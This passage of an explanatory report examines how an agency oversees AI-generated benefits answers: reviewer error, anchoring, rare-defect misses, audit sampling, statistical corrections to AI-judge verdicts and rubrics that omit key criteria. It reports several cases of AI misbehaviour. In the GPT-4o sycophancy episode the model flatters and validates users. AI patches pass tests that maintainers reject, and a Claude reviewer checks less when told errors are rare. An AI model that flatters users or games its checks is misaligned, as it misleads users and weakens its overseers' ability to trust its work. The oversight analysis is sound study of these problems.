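People also miss errors, even when asked to look for them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the written rules for which figures count.

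Last year's income limit resembles a figure from the wrong year. If the agency's reviewers caught 77% of the defects in their queue, they would miss 92 of the 400, almost as many as the 100 the judge misses. At 31%, they would miss 276. Trained caseworkers would probably do better than online workers, but questions about benefits often involve applying rules.

An error that reviewers miss may get no further check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In one version, people review the cases that AI flags, and only unflagged cases can go through ordinary review. This made the system more vulnerable to reviewers failing to correct a flagged error than to the AI missing one. The simulation assumes its error rates, so it shows how a failure spreads through the system but not how often one happens.

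How the agency organises the work can also affect what reviewers report. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they reported an error. These participants missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An agency that mainly wants to avoid missed defects could let reviewers mark a fault and leave the rewriting to someone else. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but participants sceptical of AI caught more errors.

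Every participant saw an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the suggestions contributed to the mistakes. A study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives a clearer measure. The radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees is called anchoring. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and about a third of the rest wrong, so the effect may be smaller with a real system. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring among online workers on subjective tasks but leaves open whether experts resist it better. The radiologists'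 results suggest that experience reduces anchoring but does not prevent it.

An agency can reduce anchoring by asking reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the judge's. This takes longer because reviewers can't go straight to the criterion that the answer supposedly failed, so the agency could do it only for high-stakes cases. The same precaution makes sense for AI judges, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that earlier scores make their evaluations less independent.

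Reviewers' confidence does not show whether they have checked well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident after missing a defect that nothing on the screen revealed. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The samples are small, but a visible failure may make people more careful only briefly.

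### When defects are rare

About 30% of the answers in the agency's review queue are defective, compared with only 1.2% of the released answers, so reviewers who check released answers will mostly find nothing wrong. People tend to miss rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more when at most one image in ten contains the target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport security staff are also susceptible. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets are present in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Most of this research concerns images, so the exact miss rates may not apply to reading text.

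Tiredness and boredom only partly explain why people miss rare targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that attention can decline within ten minutes of simple monitoring. But in experiments with one common and one rare type of target, people missed more of the rare type even though they were finding targets regularly. Similarly, if most defects in the agency's queue are outdated figures, its reviewers may overlook the occasional answer that tells someone to stop paying rent.

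Adding reviewers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, except in a condition with 10% positive cases, where individuals already missed more than half of the positives. A majority vote increases the miss rate in that situation. If three people independently miss 30% of defects, their majority misses about 22%, but if each misses 55%, the majority misses about 57%.

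One remedy is to give reviewers short batches with many known defects and tell them afterwards what they missed. One group of researchers tried seven changes in visual search, and only this one improved detection of rare targets, though it also increased false alarms.

Better AI can make the problem worse by making defects rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. AI reviewers may also check less when they expect fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked financial summaries after researchers told it the true error rate. Halving that rate reduced its lookups by about 1.5 per review. An agency that uses a stronger judge should probably not tell it that most answers are sound.

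### More answers than reviewers can read

If each review takes three minutes, the agency's 1,350 flagged answers require 67.5 hours of work a day. Suppose reviewers have only 40 hours a day. They can then read 800 answers, leaving 550 unread. If the unread answers stay in the queue, the backlog reaches 11,000 after 20 working days. A new answer at the end of the queue then waits almost 14 working days, which is too long for someone who needs help with this month's rent.

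Reviewers could instead work faster and spend 107 seconds on each answer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of what may happen when people have more to review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to 1.5 times theirs, so the load per reviewer doubled.

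The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Meanwhile, AI review grew from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

The company continued to accept about the same share of pull requests, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss defects and problems that appear later. A reviewer may also read carefully and approve without commenting. Still, an organisation that counted only completed reviews would not have noticed that reviewers were commenting on a smaller share of the work.

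The agency can catch more defects in 40 hours by having reviewers read the lowest-scoring answers first. A random 800 of the 1,350 flagged answers would contain about 237 of the 400 defects. In the earlier table of scores, the 500 answers that scored below 0.60 contained 300 defects, and the other 850 contained 100. If reviewers read those 500 first and then 300 of the others, their 800 answers would contain about 335 defects. Rushing through all 1,350 is better only if reviewers still catch at least 84% of the defects they would catch at normal speed.

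The order should also depend on the stakes. In the example from the previous section, 200 of the released answers concerned eviction, and 40 of those were defective. If reviewers read these 200 instead of 200 from the group that scored between 0.60 and 0.84, they see 40 defects instead of about 24, and each has more serious consequences.

A stronger judge could shorten the queue by checking the 850 answers in that middle group first. If it flags 90 of the 100 defective answers and 75 of the 750 sound ones, reviewers receive 665 answers in total, which take about 33 hours to check, and the agency releases ten more defective answers. Errors that both judges make can cancel much of the time saved. The first judge wrongly flagged all 750 sound answers, and if the stronger judge repeats half of those mistakes, the queue grows to 965 answers and takes about 48 hours.

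Better confidence estimates could also reduce the amount of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%, presumably because the second was better at identifying its own errors. At 10,000 answers a day, the difference would be 960 reviews, or 48 hours of reviewing, per day.

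Without a stronger judge, the agency must decide what to do with the 550 flagged answers that nobody has time to read. If reviewers start with the lowest scores, the unread answers contain about 65 defects, and releasing them would cause about €13,000 of harm a day at €200 per defect. Refusing to answer would be cheaper than releasing them if sending someone elsewhere costs less than about €24 on average, but 485 of the 550 people would lose a correct answer. Another 27.5 hours of review would cost €2,750 and prevent all of the harm if reviewers caught every defect.

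## Auditing a sample of what was released

Even after reviewers have checked all 1,350 flagged answers and found 400 defects, the benefits agency doesn't know how many defects are among the 8,650 answers it released unread. The judge's detection rate depends on that number, x:

detection rate = 400 ÷ (400 + x)

If the released answers contain no defects, the judge caught 100% of the day's defects. If they contain 100, as in the example so far, it caught 80%, and if they contain 1,600, it caught 20%. The reviewers would get the same results in all three cases, however carefully they worked.

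Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive test only when a screening result looks suspicious, so they rarely learn whether the other patients have the disease. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Checking some of the other patients helps only if researchers weight the results correctly. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five. If researchers pool the biopsies, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But the 40 patients represent 400,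 so their five cases represent about 50. Begg and Greenes's correction scales up both groups, which gives about 67 detected cases out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced whom the doctors biopsied. The agency would break that assumption if it audited only the released answers that users complained about. Complaints are a good way to find defects, but a man who is wrongly told he doesn't qualify may never learn of the mistake. To estimate how many released answers are defective, the agency has to sample at random from all of them.

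It is easy to choose an audit sample badly. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), the human audit of an AI judge used the first rows of each sample file. One file was sorted by category, so its audit covered only one category and left the judge's performance on the others unknown.

The agency should also check the flagged and released answers equally well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when doctors use a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones. The same could happen if experienced caseworkers checked the flagged answers and someone else skimmed the released ones.

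### What 300 audited answers can show

If reviewers label a random sample of 300 of the 8,650 released answers, at three minutes each, the work takes 15 hours. The released answers contain 100 defects of the kinds the rubric names, so the sample would contain about 3.5 of them on average (300 × 100 ÷ 8,650). About 95% of samples this size would contain between one and seven, and 3% would contain none.

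One defect in the sample implies 29 among all released answers, and seven imply 202. The same judge would therefore appear to detect 93% of defects if the sample contained one defect and 66% if it contained seven. Similarly, in Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one missed case instead of two raised the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. They consider the standard corrections inadequate when a study finds so few missed cases.

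The audit can support a less precise claim. If at most two of the 300 answers are defective, the agency can use the binomial bound described earlier to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of released answers are defective. Three defects would be just too many to support that claim. At the true defect rate of 1.2%, the agency would find two or fewer in only about one audit in three.

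Changes in the defect rate are also hard to detect. If the share of defective answers doubles, the expected number in the sample rises to about seven. An agency that investigated whenever it found seven or more would notice the change in 58% of audits, but would also investigate in 6% of audits when nothing had changed. Five audits together would contain about 17 defects at the old rate and 36 at the new one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

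### Sampling each score group separately

The agency can also divide the released answers into groups by score and draw a random sample from each. This is called stratified sampling. The estimate weights each group by its size:

estimated defect rate = sum over groups of πⱼ × (dⱼ ÷ nⱼ)

Here πⱼ is the share of released answers in group j, nⱼ is the number audited in that group, and dⱼ is the number of defects among them. In the earlier table, 2,000 released answers scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and 6,650 scored 0.95 or more. Suppose the agency audits 150 from each group and finds five defects in the lower-scoring group and one in the other. The estimated defect rate is 0.231 × 3.33% + 0.769 × 0.67%, or about 1.3%. Without the weights it would be 6 ÷ 300, or 2%, which is higher because lower-scoring answers make up half the sample but less than a quarter of released answers.

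This works even if the judge's scores or confidence are badly calibrated, because they only determine which group an answer belongs to. The defect rate in each group comes from human labels on a random sample, so it is correct on average, and the group sizes come from the agency's logs. If the scores were unrelated to quality, grouping the answers wouldn't help, but the estimate would still be unbiased.

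In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They knew all the correct answers, so they could simulate audits that used only some of them. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated each kind of audit 5,000 times. With 200 labels divided equally among the groups, the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points. The best possible division, which requires knowing in advance how much correctness varies within each group, reduced it to 2.41.

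Equal division did badly because the groups differed greatly in size, so many labels went to small groups that hardly affected the total. A plain random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so most of the improvement came from avoiding equal division.

Equal division is sometimes the better choice. The agency's two groups are less uneven, and the smaller one contains most of the defects. With 300 labels, the agency's estimate would typically be off by 0.61 points under proportional division and 0.55 under equal division. But the agency can't know this until it finds out where its defects are, so proportional division is the safer start. Choi and colleagues also tried labelling ten answers per group first to decide where the remaining labels should go. For the agency, this pilot would find no defects in two cases out of three.

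All these estimates depend on drawing the sample at random. If 300 labelled answers include six defects, then judging by the labels alone, the full 8,650 could contain anywhere from 6 to 8,356 defects. Random selection makes the extremes very unlikely.

### Correcting the judge's acceptance rate

The judge has already given a verdict on every answer, but its acceptance rate underestimates quality. It accepts 86.5% of answers, while 95% are sound. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives a correction for this kind of gap.

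Let θ be the share of answers that are sound, s the share of sound answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of defective answers that it accepts. The earlier formula for the flagged share can be rewritten for the acceptance rate, a:

a = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (a − f) ÷ (s − f)

The agency's judge accepts 90% of sound answers and 20% of defective ones, so θ = (0.865 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.665 ÷ 0.7 = 0.95. The share of released answers that are defective is then f × (1 − θ) ÷ a = 0.2 × 0.05 ÷ 0.865, again about 1.2%.

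The uncorrected rate can also be too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a formula for when the two kinds of error cancel out. For the agency's judge, this happens when two-thirds of answers are sound. If fewer are sound, the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects, so its acceptance rate overstates how many of the assistant's answers are sound.

The agency has to estimate s and f from human labels, and small errors in these estimates have large effects. If it put s at 0.89 instead of 0.90, the estimated defect rate would fall from 5% to 3.6%. At 0.86, the formula would give an impossible result, with 101% of answers estimated to be sound. The labels also have to include released answers, because leaving them out would distort both rates through verification bias.

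Human labels may need the same correction, as Choi and colleagues show. Suppose auditors catch 77% of defects and wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as defective. In 300 released answers, they would report about 5.6 defects, about three of which would be sound answers. The agency would estimate a defect rate of 1.9% instead of the true 1.2%. Having a second person check the five or six reported defects would remove most of the false reports, but it would not find the defects that the first auditor missed.

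### Why the judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 cases

Choi and colleagues calculated when the corrected judge needs fewer human labels than a direct audit of a random sample. Eight models answered the MMLU-Pro questions, and each also judged the other seven, which gives 56 pairs of model and judge. For each pair, the researchers calculated this ratio:

labels for a direct audit ÷ labels for the judge = θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² ÷ [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))]²

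The judge saves labels if the ratio is above 1, which was true of only six pairs. It was true of no pairs on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images.

Most of the judges accepted nearly all correct answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones, which leaves only a small gap between s and f. The correction divides by that gap, so it magnifies every error in the estimated rates, and the researchers need more labels to compensate. A judge's overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet the ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 judged 89% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, correctly and had the highest ratio, 1.45.

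With the agency's numbers, the ratio is also 0.25, so the judge would require four times as many human labels as a direct audit. The ratio leaves out the cost of running the judge and of finding enough defective answers to label, so it makes the judge look better than it is. When Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judge, the best of the six pairs saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, and the worst only if it cost more than $21.55.

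### Combining many judge ratings with few human ones

In the Rogan–Gladen correction, human labels serve only to measure the judge. They are also direct evidence of how good the answers are, and a two-stage design uses them for both purposes. The judge rates every answer, people label a random sample, and the estimate starts from the human labels:

estimated defect rate = share defective in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

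Suppose people label 300 of the day's 10,000 answers and find 16 defective, or 5.3%. The judge flagged 15% of the sample but only 13.5% of all answers, so the sample probably has a slightly higher defect rate than the full set. Correcting for this with λ = 0.28 lowers the estimate to 4.9%.

The number λ determines how much the judge's ratings count. Setting it to 1 gives a method called prediction-powered inference, and a refinement, PPI++, chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Their formulas give these results for the agency:

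| Method, with 300 human labels | Typical error in the defect rate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.5 points |
| Two-stage estimate, λ = 1 | 1.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points |
| Two-stage estimate, λ = 0.28 | 1.1 points |

Relying fully on this judge is therefore worse than ignoring it, while using it a little is slightly better.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels a two-stage design can save. The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human labels that the judge's ratings predict. If a study would need 200 human labels without a judge and R² is 0.70, then 65 are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items. If R² is 0, the judge saves no labels. However many items the judge rates, the number of human labels needed cannot fall below the original number times 1 − R².

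For the agency's judge, R² is about 0.20 across all answers, so 242 labels used with the judge's scores would give as precise an estimate as 300 labels alone. The judge is almost no help among released answers alone, because it has passed all of them. Knowing which of the two score groups a released answer belongs to predicts only about 1.4% of the variation, which would save about four labels out of 300.

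The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful between audits. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that it remains unbiased when the share of sound answers changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. If the agency's defect rate doubles to 10%, the judge accepts 83% of answers, and the correction gives (0.83 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or 90% sound, which is right. Prediction-powered inference with labels from before the change would underestimate the defect rate at 8.5%.

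But the judge's rates may change with the model it is judging. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. For one judge, Mistral Large, the gap between s and f was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same rates to correct both models' results could make the worse model appear better with high statistical confidence.

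Suppose the agency replaces its assistant, and the judge now accepts 95% of sound answers and 40% of defective ones. If 10% of the new assistant's answers are defective, the judge accepts 89.5% of all its answers. Correcting that figure with the old rates would give a defect rate of 0.7%, so the agency would conclude that the assistant had improved when the defect rate had doubled. Fiedler advises measuring the gap separately for each model before reusing any rates.

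### Choosing which answers to audit

A random sample of released answers consists almost entirely of sound ones, so people could correct more of the judge's mistakes by looking where mistakes are likely. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for judges that choose the better of two answers. The method trains a small model on a few verdicts that people have checked, to predict whether a person would agree with the judge. It then adjusts the predictions for uncertain cases by comparing them with similar cases that have more evidence. People label some of the cases that remain uncertain, and the cycle repeats until the predictions settle.

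On coding questions, this raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 human labels. Four simpler methods received 590 labels each, and all lowered agreement. The choice of cases accounted for only part of AURA's advantage. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, agreement rose by 3.33 points when the system chose the cases for people to label and by 2.80 points when it picked them at random.

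AURA corrects individual verdicts and does not estimate an error rate. If the agency counted defects only among the cases such a system selected, it would overestimate the defect rate, because the system favours doubtful cases.

The agency can concentrate on risky answers and still get an unbiased estimate if it selects answers at random with known probabilities and weights each labelled answer by one divided by its probability of selection. In the earlier example, 200 of the released answers concern eviction and 40 of those are defective, while the other 8,450 contain 60 defects. If the agency audits 100 of the eviction answers and 200 of the others, each defect in an eviction answer counts as two and each defect in the others counts as about 42. The audit would find about 21 defects, compared with 3.5 in a simple random sample of 300 answers, and its estimate of the total would be about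 as precise.

These probabilities can also change during the audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an audit of a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with people 88% of the time overall, ranging from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditing program learned to sample mostly from the weak categories.

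"Anytime-valid" means auditors can look at the results after every label and stop when they have seen enough, without invalidating the conclusion. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes an anytime-valid method in which people label about 5% to 15% of cases. In simulations, its conclusions remained valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of cases, because their validity comes from randomly selecting which cases people label. Worse judges only increase the number of labels the method needs.

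### What an audit record has to hold

The agency can calculate these estimates only if it has kept a record of how it handled each answer. The table shows what the record might contain for an answer that quotes last year's income limit, an error the judge missed.

| Entry | Example | Why the agency needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric version | Version 7 | To check whether the criterion existed when the judge scored the answer |
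| Judge version, with its prompt and evidence | Version 3, benefit rules of 1 March | To avoid mixing the error rates of different judges |
| Verdicts and score | All criteria met, 1.00 | To compare the judge with the auditor |
| Route | Released, pass mark 0.85 | To place the answer in the right group |
| Final decision | Sent unchanged | To know what the user received |
| Probability of selection for audit | 1 in 42 | To weight the answer in the estimate |
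| Auditor's label | Income limit out of date | To count the defect |

The auditor should enter a label before seeing the judge's verdict, to avoid anchoring. The system should then store both, because overwriting a wrong verdict with the auditor's label would hide the judge's mistake.

*Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) shows how missing records can limit an audit. The project it examines turned synthetic Japanese care reports into structured notes. To test error detection, the developers planted 69 errors in 47 of the notes. The records did not preserve the detector's independent output, so there was no way to tell from them how many planted errors the detector found by itself. Only 22 of the 47 notes had a usable final review, and all 22 came from the same batch.

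A record of the sampling can also show that nobody picked convenient cases. *MisleadQA* (2026), a set of test questions with misleading context, selected 150 items for a human audit before any labelling began. It recorded the random seed and hashes of the source data, the sample and the assignment of items to annotators. Anyone with the data and the sampling code can repeat the selection and check that it produces the same 150 items.

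## Why a missing criterion goes unnoticed at every stage

The benefits agency's audit counts an answer as defective only if it breaks a criterion in the rubric. Suppose the agency had left the application deadline out of its rubric, and 200 of the 9,500 answers a day that met every criterion didn't give the date. The audit would count none of those 200 as defective, but people who relied on them might apply too late.

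The judge treats these 200 answers as sound. It wrongly flags 10% of sound answers, so it flags 20 of the 200 for unrelated reasons and passes the other 180. The answers released unread therefore contain 280 defects instead of 100, and the true defect rate is 280 ÷ 8,650, or about 3.2%. An audit with the same rubric finds only the 100 and puts the rate at about 1.2%.

| | Released unread | Break a criterion | Lack only the deadline | Measured defect rate | True defect rate |
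|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Agency's judge | 8,650 | 100 | 180 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Perfect judge | 9,500 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 2.1% |

A perfect judge would bring the measured rate to zero but the true rate only to 2.1%. It would also release 20 more answers that omit the deadline than the agency's judge does, because it never mistakenly flags an answer that meets the rubric. The agency's judge sends those 20 to a reviewer, who might notice the omission, but a reviewer who keeps to the rubric will record them as false alarms and release them.

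If a missing deadline costs €200, as the average defect does, the 200 answers cause €40,000 of harm a day. That is more than the €26,750 the agency calculated as the combined daily cost of reviews and missed defects.

### The same rubric at every stage

Suppose the assistant tells the man who asked about his rent that he qualifies, quotes the current income limit and lists the right documents, but doesn't mention that applications close on 31 March. The rubric has no criterion for deadlines, so the judge finds every criterion met and gives a score of 1.00 with 99% confidence. That confidence is justified, because every verdict is correct. Recalibrating the judge would change nothing, since the reference labels follow the same rubric and also mark the answer as sound.

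The routing rule doesn't escalate a confident verdict. Even if the agency sent the answer to a stronger judge, that judge would apply the same criteria and probably reach the same verdict with more confidence. Its written reasons might mention the missing date, but the loop acts on the verdicts, and nobody reads the reasons for an answer that passes.

Human reviewers don't catch a missing criterion if they follow the same rubric. Two reviewers who applied it perfectly to all 10,000 answers would have a kappa of 1, and both would pass all 200 answers that lack a deadline. Kappa measures only how consistent the reviewers are with each other. In the Hindustan Times article, Tallam calls consistency reliability and separates it from validity, which is measuring the right thing.

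Reviewers would disagree about these answers only if one of them looked beyond the rubric. An agency that treats disagreement as a mistake may then train that reviewer to stay within it. Tallam also objects to settling disagreements by averaging or majority vote, because this discards information. A majority vote would overrule a single reviewer who noticed the missing deadline.

A stricter threshold can't stop an answer that already has a perfect score. The statistical guarantees described earlier don't help either, because they limit only how many released answers the labellers would call defective. The agency could correctly certify that fewer than 2.5% of its released answers break the rubric while 3.2% of them are defective.

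The omission also distorts the cost calculation. Suppose the 180 answers are spread across the two released score groups in the same proportions as other sound answers. The true risk for answers that score 0.95 or more is then about 2.5% instead of 0.45%, right at the agency's cut-off for review. For those between 0.85 and 0.94, it is about 5.5% instead of 3.5%. Reviewing more of these answers would prevent none of this harm, because reviewers who use the same rubric would catch none of the missing deadlines.

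In the audit, a random sample of 300 released answers would contain about six that lack only the deadline, and auditors would mark all six as sound. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth. If the agency audited all 8,650 answers, it would find 100 defects and could report a defect rate of 1.2% with no sampling error. The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same limit, because it adjusts the judge's results to match the human labels.

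Monitoring for change would also miss a deterioration. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes shorter answers, and the number of answers that lack only the deadline doubles to 400. If the number that break a criterion stays at 500, the judge still flags 13.5% of answers and the audit still finds 1.2% defective, but the true defect rate rises to 5.3%.

### Construct underrepresentation

Testing specialists have long called this fault "construct underrepresentation." In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) uses "construct" for the quality a test is supposed to measure, such as mathematical knowledge. The construct is underrepresented when the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of that quality.

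The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores also reflect something the test was not meant to measure. Messick gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers get lower scores than their knowledge deserves. An AI judge that favours long answers has a similar fault. The agency can detect this bias by comparing the judge's scores with careful human labels, but the comparison won't reveal a missing criterion if the labellers use the same rubric. Messick thinks all assessments have both faults to some degree.

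Messick also argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the action based on it, and is not a fixed property of the test. The agency's rubric may be adequate for deciding whether an answer states the eligibility rules correctly, but it is a mistake to treat a score of 1.00 as evidence that the man has what he needs to claim his benefit. A team therefore can't tell whether its rubric is complete until it decides how it will use the score.

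Messick also distinguishes between whether a test's contents are relevant to the construct, as they should be, and whether together they represent all its important parts, as they also should. The expert check of PRBench's criteria described earlier could confirm only relevance, because the experts judged each criterion separately.

A narrow educational test can harm the people who take it. Messick warns against low scores that people get because the test gave them no chance to show a relevant ability. In the review loop, the assistant scores too high on a narrow rubric, and the harm falls on the person who asked the question, while the assistant's developers may be quite satisfied with the result.

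Messick recommends comparing scores with other measures of the same construct and with outcomes outside the test. If the scores mean what people think they mean, they should relate to those measures and outcomes as expected. In software, a team can compare a change's score with whether the project accepts the change.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and a program runs tests to check whether the patch solves the problem. The tests act as the rubric. Because a program applies them, there is little room for judge error, although a test can be faulty.

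METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these test results with project maintainers' decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests. The pull requests came from five models and covered 95 problems. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each one or ask for changes, without being told whether a person or an AI had written the code.

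Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across the five models, the average test score was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rate, compared with a gap of 35 points without the adjustment. METR got similar results when it counted a patch as successful if maintainers considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so small final objections do not explain the gap.

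Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, neither of which the tests checked. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the original problem, so the tests were incomplete even as a check on whether the code worked. In a loop that released every patch that passed the tests, neither a more accurate test program nor repeating the tests would have revealed these faults.

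The maintainers were much less consistent than the tests, which all the human patches passed, but the maintainers' judgment was the better guide to whether the code was fit to use. An agency choosing between a rubric and experienced caseworkers could likewise make the wrong choice if it compared only their consistency.

The study probably understates some problems and overstates others. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the patches easier to accept. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable code, and suggests that better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may do better.

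The evidence that the gap was growing is weaker. The models' test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than their acceptance rates, but this difference was only marginally significant. It shrank to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A missing criterion can also affect the decision to release a model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

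OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The company tested the model on fixed sets of questions, ran safety evaluations and had internal experts try it. It also ran A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that people liked the update. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy.

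Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the measurements were favourable. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was undesirable. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned this knowledge into a check that could stop a release. The benefits agency could be in the same position if its caseworkers all knew that deadlines mattered but none of them had written the rubric.

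Accounts differ on how clearly the experts had identified the fault. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If that account is right, the team had named the missing criterion before release, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable measurements.

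The A/B test was worse than a rubric that merely omits a property, because users may reward the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. Participants preferred the sycophantic models, even though a single conversation with one made them less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. In the benefits example, the man might rate his answer highly because he doesn't yet know he needs a date.

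OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI replaced the update with a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also included among those he called too sycophantic. Comparing a new version only with the previous one can miss a fault that both have.

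### What OpenAI changed and whether it worked

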